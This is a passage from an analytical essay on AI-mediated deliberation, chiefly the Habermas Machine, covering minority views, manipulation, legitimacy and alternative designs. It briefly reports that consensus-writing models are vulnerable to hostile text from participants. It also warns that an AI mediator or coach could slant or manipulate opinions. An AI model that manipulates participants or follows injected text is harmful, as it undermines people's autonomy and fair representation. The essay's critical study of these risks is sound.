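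These numbers are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.125 corresponds to one point on the human raters' five-point scale. The largest gap is therefore about two thirds of a point and the smaller one about a sixth. When the researchers used software to pick out opinions with unusual content across all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, or roughly 0.3 points, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random. All 18 models showed a similar gap, so choosing a different model would not remove it.

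Some of the gap may be harmless. The software classified a person who uses AI to help ferment kombucha as a minority, and a summary for policymakers can reasonably leave that out. The scoring model is also imperfect. Its scores have a correlation of about 0.5 with human ratings, and it may give unusual opinions lower scores whatever the summary contains. But the gap also appeared among people who described themselves as a minority, and the two methods identified largely different people. This makes it more likely that the gap reflects a general tendency.

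DeliberationBank tested ordinary models that read all the opinions and wrote a summary in one go, not the Habermas Machine. These models lacked the Habermas Machine's personalized reward model, election among drafts and critiques. The critiques had raised the minority weight from 0.29 to 0.36. The results show what a language model tends to do without those corrections. Whether the corrections would still work with a thousand people is unknown.

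In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that optimizing for endorsement in a large group might produce short statements with little substance, and that nobody could easily check a statement drawn from 1,000 opinions. They propose dividing the 1,000 people among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, merge these in groups of ten, and then merge the ten results into one. People could inspect the text at every stage.

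This could erase a large minority's views. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people oppose votes at 16 and the organizers spread them evenly, three to a table. If each table's statement supports the majority's position, the first merge turns 700 supporters and 300 opponents into 100 statements in favour, so the second merge starts from apparent unanimity. Random seating would help only slightly. On average, opponents would form a majority at about five tables and tie at ten, so 30% of the people would control 5% of the statements. They would almost certainly lose every cluster at the next stage.

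Proportionate weighting at each table would be better but would solve only part of the problem. Using the earlier scores, every table would produce a statement at 0.62, and so would every later merge. This would preserve the average position but hide the disagreement, because 100 mildly favourable statements would not show that the public was split 70 to 30. The minority could not object at the later stages unless the organizers brought its members back to read and criticise the merged text.

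A similar loss occurs when developers collect human feedback on AI answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) compared how often people accepted each of several responses with how often each one won. One response came first for 57 prompts, another for 36 and a third for 14. Yet people accepted the first two about equally often, and counting only winners discarded four fifths of the third response's support. Tables that pass on only their winning statement would lose the same kind of information.

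An obvious fix is for each table to pass on its disagreements as well as its agreements, for example that seven members favour the change and three oppose it because of parental influence. This fits the 2026 paper's account of common ground, which includes statements of what a group disagrees about.

Chooi and colleagues propose a procedure that does not use tables. It generates a large set of statements, picks a voter at random, and removes the statement that voter likes least, then repeats this with new random voters until one statement is left. The number of votes needed does not depend on the size of the population, and the result is very likely to be a statement that no sizeable coalition has grounds to block. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formal guarantee requires about 10,800 statements, although 20 were enough in their simulations.

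### Three routes to manipulation

The machine relies on participants writing what they believe. Those in the UK experiments had little reason to misstate their views, since no policy depended on the result. If every member has equal weight in a group of five, one supporter who writes an opinion that scores 1.0 instead of 0.8 raises the average by only 0.04. A coordinated faction could move it further, and people who use the system repeatedly may learn how to influence the result. In the 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues call for research on detecting insincere opinions and rewarding honest ones, and for red teaming, in which testers try to break the system. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) reports that models that write consensus statements are vulnerable to hostile text from participants, and that defences reduced the problem.

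The people who run the system have more power than any participant. They choose the questions, the training data and the voting rule, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the argument that these choices build in a particular idea of what deliberation is for. The training data affects whose preferences the reward model predicts well. People over 65 were underrepresented in the Habermas Machine's training sample, and language models can be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. When the model predicts a member's preferences wrongly, the simulated election in effect leaves out that member's actual views.

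Small design choices can also introduce a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a feature on the social network X that uses the language model Grok to explain posts. On abortion, Grok's explanations supported the author's stance more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They traced this difference to a single guideline in X's instructions to the model. Users who see only the explanations would be unlikely to discover such a cause, so operators would need to publish their instructions and let outsiders test them.

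In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose showing members the reward model's prediction of how they would rank the statements and letting them correct it. Members could also answer a clarifying question when the prediction is uncertain. This would fix the spoiled ballots, but the 64 drafts behind a single vote come to about 8,000 words, so members could realistically check only a few. Correction also gives a dishonest member a more direct way to influence the vote than writing an exaggerated opinion, and it does not restore views that the writing model left out of every draft.

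The mediator's wording can persuade people even when participants and operators are honest. The UK experiments suggest that something about the mediated process changes minds. Voting and critiques protect members against a slanted statement when they recognize the slant, but less so when the statement persuades them, because they will then rank it highly.

One safeguard in the 2026 paper is to have a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts before the group sees them, though this adds the facilitator's own slant. Another is to keep monitoring whether the statements lean one way and whether opinions shift the same way. A more decisive test would randomly assign groups statements that lean slightly in opposite directions and compare how their opinions change. Unlike the assembly analysis, this test would create the differences in slant whose effects it measures.

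## Whether AI mediation is democratic: legitimacy and collective agency

A decision is legitimate if people have good reason to accept it, even when they disagree with it. An AI mediator could treat minorities fairly and resist manipulation, yet still produce decisions that lack legitimacy. Supporters of AI mediation hope it will make decisions more legitimate by letting far more people deliberate. Several critics reply that people who use the Habermas Machine are not deliberating.

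### The case in favour

In 1991, the political scientist James Fishkin argued that three democratic goals are hard to achieve together, a problem called Fishkin's trilemma. The goals are mass participation, political equality (everyone's voice counts the same) and deliberation. An election gives millions of people an equal vote but doesn't require them to think the issue through. An online forum lets anyone join the argument, but organised groups can dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample receives balanced information, discusses the issue and answers the same survey before and after. This combines equality with deliberation, but only for the people in the sample.

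In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that AI mediation could ease the trilemma. They say no human could combine a thousand written opinions into one statement, whereas the amount of text leading language models can read at once grew about a thousandfold between 2022 and 2025. Wider participation would bring in people who are usually left out of deliberation but have to live with the result. The design also promotes equality, since members write in private and each gets one vote in the simulated election.

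The machine does less to improve the quality of deliberation, because it works with whatever people write, true or not. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could answer factual questions from vetted sources, much as experts do at a citizens' assembly, or coach people who struggle to put their views into words. They also warn that an AI coach that builds rapport with someone is well placed to manipulate them.

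The experiments don't show that the machine resolves the trilemma. So far, the machine has offered equality and some deliberation to small groups, which deliberative polls already do. Faster drafting also removes only part of the burden of taking part. If a million people each spent 15 minutes on one question, that would still take 250,000 hours. A weekend assembly would take far more of each person's time, but people need some prospect of making a difference to give even 15 minutes.

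### From agreement to collective action

The *Science* paper calls agreement a prerequisite for acting collectively, and its abstract presents the machine as a way to promote collective action in a divided world. The reasoning seems to be that divided groups cannot act, but a good mediator can find a position they share, which they can then act on. The experiments tested only whether the mediator could find a shared position, and no group had to carry out its statement.

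Collective agency is a group's ability to form shared aims and act on them. A common view is that societies are losing this ability. According to The GovLab, Michiel Bakker, one of the machine's designers, made a similar point at a public talk in February 2025, saying that meaningful deliberation is becoming harder. That concern explains why the team built the machine, but it isn't evidence that AI can restore collective agency, and the DeepMind studies offer no direct evidence that it can.

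Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a case where public deliberation led to action. In the early 2000s, critics in the United States asked whether the system for allocating donor kidneys treated older patients fairly and took enough account of medical urgency. After 20 years and many rounds of public consultation, a new algorithm that weighs ten factors replaced the old one, and doctors and patient groups praised it. An AI mediator could have collected opinions and drafted proposals faster, though it is unclear how much time that would have saved. Unlike the discussions in the machine's groups, the consultations also concerned a system that people with authority could change in response.

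Agreement is therefore not enough for collective agency. Five strangers who agree on votes at 16 can't lower the voting age. Agreement isn't always necessary either, since parliaments pass laws by majority vote while their members still disagree. People usually turn opinions into action through an organisation such as a party, a union or a campaign, and the machine's process gives these organisations no role. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, an essay by Farrell and Han, similarly argues that the appeal of small citizen forums rests on the attractive but implausible idea that democracy can do without power relations, and so without politics.

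### What Habermas meant by agreement

The DeepMind team credited Habermas with the idea that ideal deliberation ends in agreement. The blog post *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024) points out that the book they cite, *The Theory of Communicative Action*, contains no such statement.

In that theory, people can coordinate in two ways. In strategic action, each person chooses the most effective means to their own ends. In communicative action, they coordinate on the basis of shared norms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* explains. A campaigner for votes at 16 acts strategically by saying whatever will win support, and communicatively by offering reasons that others could accept and being willing to change position in response to theirs.

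In Habermas's theory, people who argue seriously have to assume that agreement is possible, since it makes little sense to give someone reasons if you think no reason could ever persuade them. In a passage the blog post quotes, he writes that participants must suppose they could agree in principle if they argued openly enough and for long enough. Real discussions always stop sooner, so he is not predicting that they will end in agreement.

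Habermas is blunter in his late work *Reflections and Hypotheses on a Further Structural Transformation* (2022), where he writes that "to argue is to contradict" and that consensus in public debate is "in any case unattainable". In his view, people who care about being right will argue more fiercely, and they learn from each other's objections. He requires consensus only on constitutional principles, and that shared commitment gives a minority reason to accept, for the time being, decisions it voted against.

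For Habermas, democratic decisions get their legitimacy from a procedure in which everyone affected can take part as an equal and the decision depends on a prior discussion that has tested the relevant arguments. He thinks only institutions such as parliaments and courts can meet both conditions even approximately. The wider public contributes competing opinions, which influence those institutions through elections. Citizens must also be able to see that their disputes affect what the government does. This last condition is close to a test of collective agency, and the UK experiments could not have met it because no policy depended on them.

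Reber, in *AI and Deliberation*, calls the machine one of the last misinterpretations of Habermas before his death in 2026, and mentions no reply from him. The machine could still be useful despite its misleading name. But if Habermas is right about legitimacy, whether people had to answer each other's reasons matters more than how much they agree at the end.

### Do the participants deliberate?

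Palomo Hernández's basic objection, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), is that group members write and vote alone and never answer each other directly. Someone who worries that 16-year-olds will vote as their parents do can't ask a supporter of lowering the voting age why that doesn't matter, and the supporter never has to explain. The machine can't give that explanation on the supporter's behalf. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, argues that chatbots are not communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because the paper's standard requires a speaker to reflect on norms and revise them, and chatbots only adapt to what users type.

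*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, adds that people build trust and empathy through the friction of dealing with each other. It describes a hypothetical in which citizens sit in separate pods and make policy by talking only to the machine. The DeepMind team measured agreement and endorsement, but not whether participants came to respect people on the other side. A few survey questions could have measured this.

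Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation loses some of this, but they argue that it also makes people feel less pressure to say what sounds acceptable. Participants also often reported learning about other views. Tessler and colleagues consider it an open question whether people need to trust each other before they will accept and carry out a decision.

I would not go as far as the critics who say that no deliberation takes place.

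Reasons pass between members through the machine's text, and members can use their critiques to object to how it presents those reasons. This exchange goes further than an opinion poll, to which Reber compares such systems. But a member who rejects a reason never hears how its author would reply, and Habermas thinks people learn through that kind of back-and-forth criticism.

Palomo Hernández also argues that the machine aggregates preferences instead of helping people form them. The experiments count against the strong version of this claim, because some people did change their positions. He answers that they were responding to an algorithm's guess about what they would accept, not to an argument from a fellow citizen. The data can't show whether he is right, but researchers could test this by giving some groups statements that include the reasons for a position and other groups statements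 that give only the position. If both kinds of statement changed people's positions equally, the reasons would not explain the change.

He also calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian, meaning that the goal is the greatest total satisfaction. He bases this on the 2022 system, which could choose the statement with the highest average predicted score. The criticism is wrong about the current system, because the 2024 machine's voting rule does not add up scores and can pass over the statement with the highest average, which a utilitarian rule would never do. The underlying worry still applies, since any voting rule takes people's rankings as given, whereas deliberation should also let them ask what they ought to want.

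He also objects that the machine has to produce an agreement, so a group can't conclude that its differences are irreconcilable. Tessler and colleagues reply that a statement can include both points of agreement and points of disagreement, and that such a statement can set the agenda for a later discussion or vote. They also describe the machine's output as a proposal that people may reject, to be used within a larger process.

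This reply works for the content of a statement but less well for the procedure. The Schulze method produces a winner even if every member dislikes every candidate. Organisers could fix this by adding "none of these" to the ballot, or by discarding any winner that members rate too low. No voting rule can control whether officials treat a statement as the start of a debate or as the public's final word.

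Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but thinks that using it to generate consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement and, ultimately, people's practical autonomy. Autonomy here can mean acting on reasons you have worked out for yourself. The machine, for example, proposed spending money on turnout, which no member of the group had suggested. Human mediators make such suggestions too, and people can adopt someone else's idea without losing their autonomy. The risk is greater if they accept the idea because they assume that a machine must be neutral, a concern raised in the essay in *Communications of the ACM*. Showing people identical statements labelled as human or AI would reveal how much the label matters.

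### Control and institutions

Participants have limited power over the answer if someone else chooses the question. The DeepMind team vetted the questions for the experiments and removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive replies. Palomo Hernández notes that the team's sample questions covered horoscopes but not, for instance, regulating big technology companies. He concedes that choosing the questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that participants could set their own.

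Ownership is harder to change. Palomo Hernández suspects that the project serves as marketing for Google, by making AI look beneficial and so weakening demands to regulate it. He offers no evidence of this, but private ownership is a concern whatever Google's motives are. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists the concentration of deliberative infrastructure in private hands among the main risks of AI in deliberation. Diez and Beer (2026), in *The Infrastructural Transformation of the Public*, argue that states already act through many systems that private firms built for purposes no public authorised.

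A public body might not need DeepMind's own models. Tessler and colleagues say that one could build a version of the machine from ordinary chatbots with suitable instructions. That would reduce dependence on one company, though the best-known chatbots also belong to large firms. The 2026 paper leaves open who should train and run such a system.

Another objection is that even excellent public deliberation might do little to protect democracy. Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik argue this in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), published in the same issue of *Science* as the DeepMind study. The New World's *Critical mass* quotes their view that preventing democratic erosion requires equal attention to institutions, electoral rules and elite behaviour, and applies it to the Habermas Machine and two other studies. One of the other two found ways to reduce partisan hostility that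 did not necessarily reduce support for political violence.

This is a strong objection to the broad claim about collective action in a divided world, because a leader who wants to ignore an election result can ignore a group statement too. It is weaker against the 2026 paper's narrower claim that governments and other organisations often don't know the range of views among their members, and that AI mediation could inform them.

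### Would people accept it?

Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany about the usefulness of AI in six of twelve deliberation tasks. People were less willing to take part in deliberation facilitated by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of the technology. Respondents judged the idea of AI assistance without being shown what a system could produce.

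People who have tried AI mediation tend to be more positive about it. Tessler and colleagues cite a 2023 study of Stanford's online deliberation platform, in which participants rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants felt more often than not that they had affected the outcome.

These findings can both be true, because people who strongly distrust AI may never sign up. If such people declined invitations to a citizens' assembly, its members would not mirror the population, however fairly the machine treated those who came. Quotas for age or region would not correct this unless organisers also recruited people by their attitude to AI.

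No public body appears to have used the Habermas Machine in a real decision. Palomo Hernández wrote in October 2025 that only its designers had used it, in their own experiments. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real. They suggest that some of the most practical early uses are in universities, school boards and neighbourhood associations. These would also be good places to study collective agency, because researchers could check a year later whether a group had done what it agreed to do.

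### Designs that leave more to citizens

AI can help people take part in a discussion without writing the discussion's conclusion. The EU-funded iDem project, which Sharoff describes, simplifies official language for older people, migrants and people with intellectual disabilities. A small language model marks what needs explaining, and a larger one rewrites the sentence, for example by turning a statistic about "life expectancy at birth" into a sentence about how long babies born in Scotland could expect to live. The project found that 92 to 96% of sentences in a set of European Parliament and United Nations documents needed simplifying. Citizens still do all the arguing, which meets the main objection to the Habermas Machine but doesn't solve the problem of how thousands of people can talk to each other.

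Tessler and colleagues suggest something between the two, modelled on Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to posts. Participants would challenge each other's factual claims in a side discussion, with AI helping them find sources. A voting procedure like the machine's would then select the notes with broad support. Participants would have to respond to one another about the facts, even if a mediator still wrote the group statement.

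Other designs would keep the mediator but let participants contest how it represents them. For example, a participant could trace a sentence in the group statement back to the opinions behind it and object if it misrepresents those opinions. This would serve Habermas's idea that any result, and even the procedure itself, must remain open to challenge. However, the power to object is valuable only if someone has to respond.

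Habermolt, a 2026 system, has AI representatives deliberate for people. The Habermas Machine already does this in a limited way, because its reward model votes on drafts that members never see. Full representatives could take part in far more discussions than any person has time for. But if one changed its position in response to a good argument, the citizen it represented would not have heard that argument and might have no reason to accept the result.
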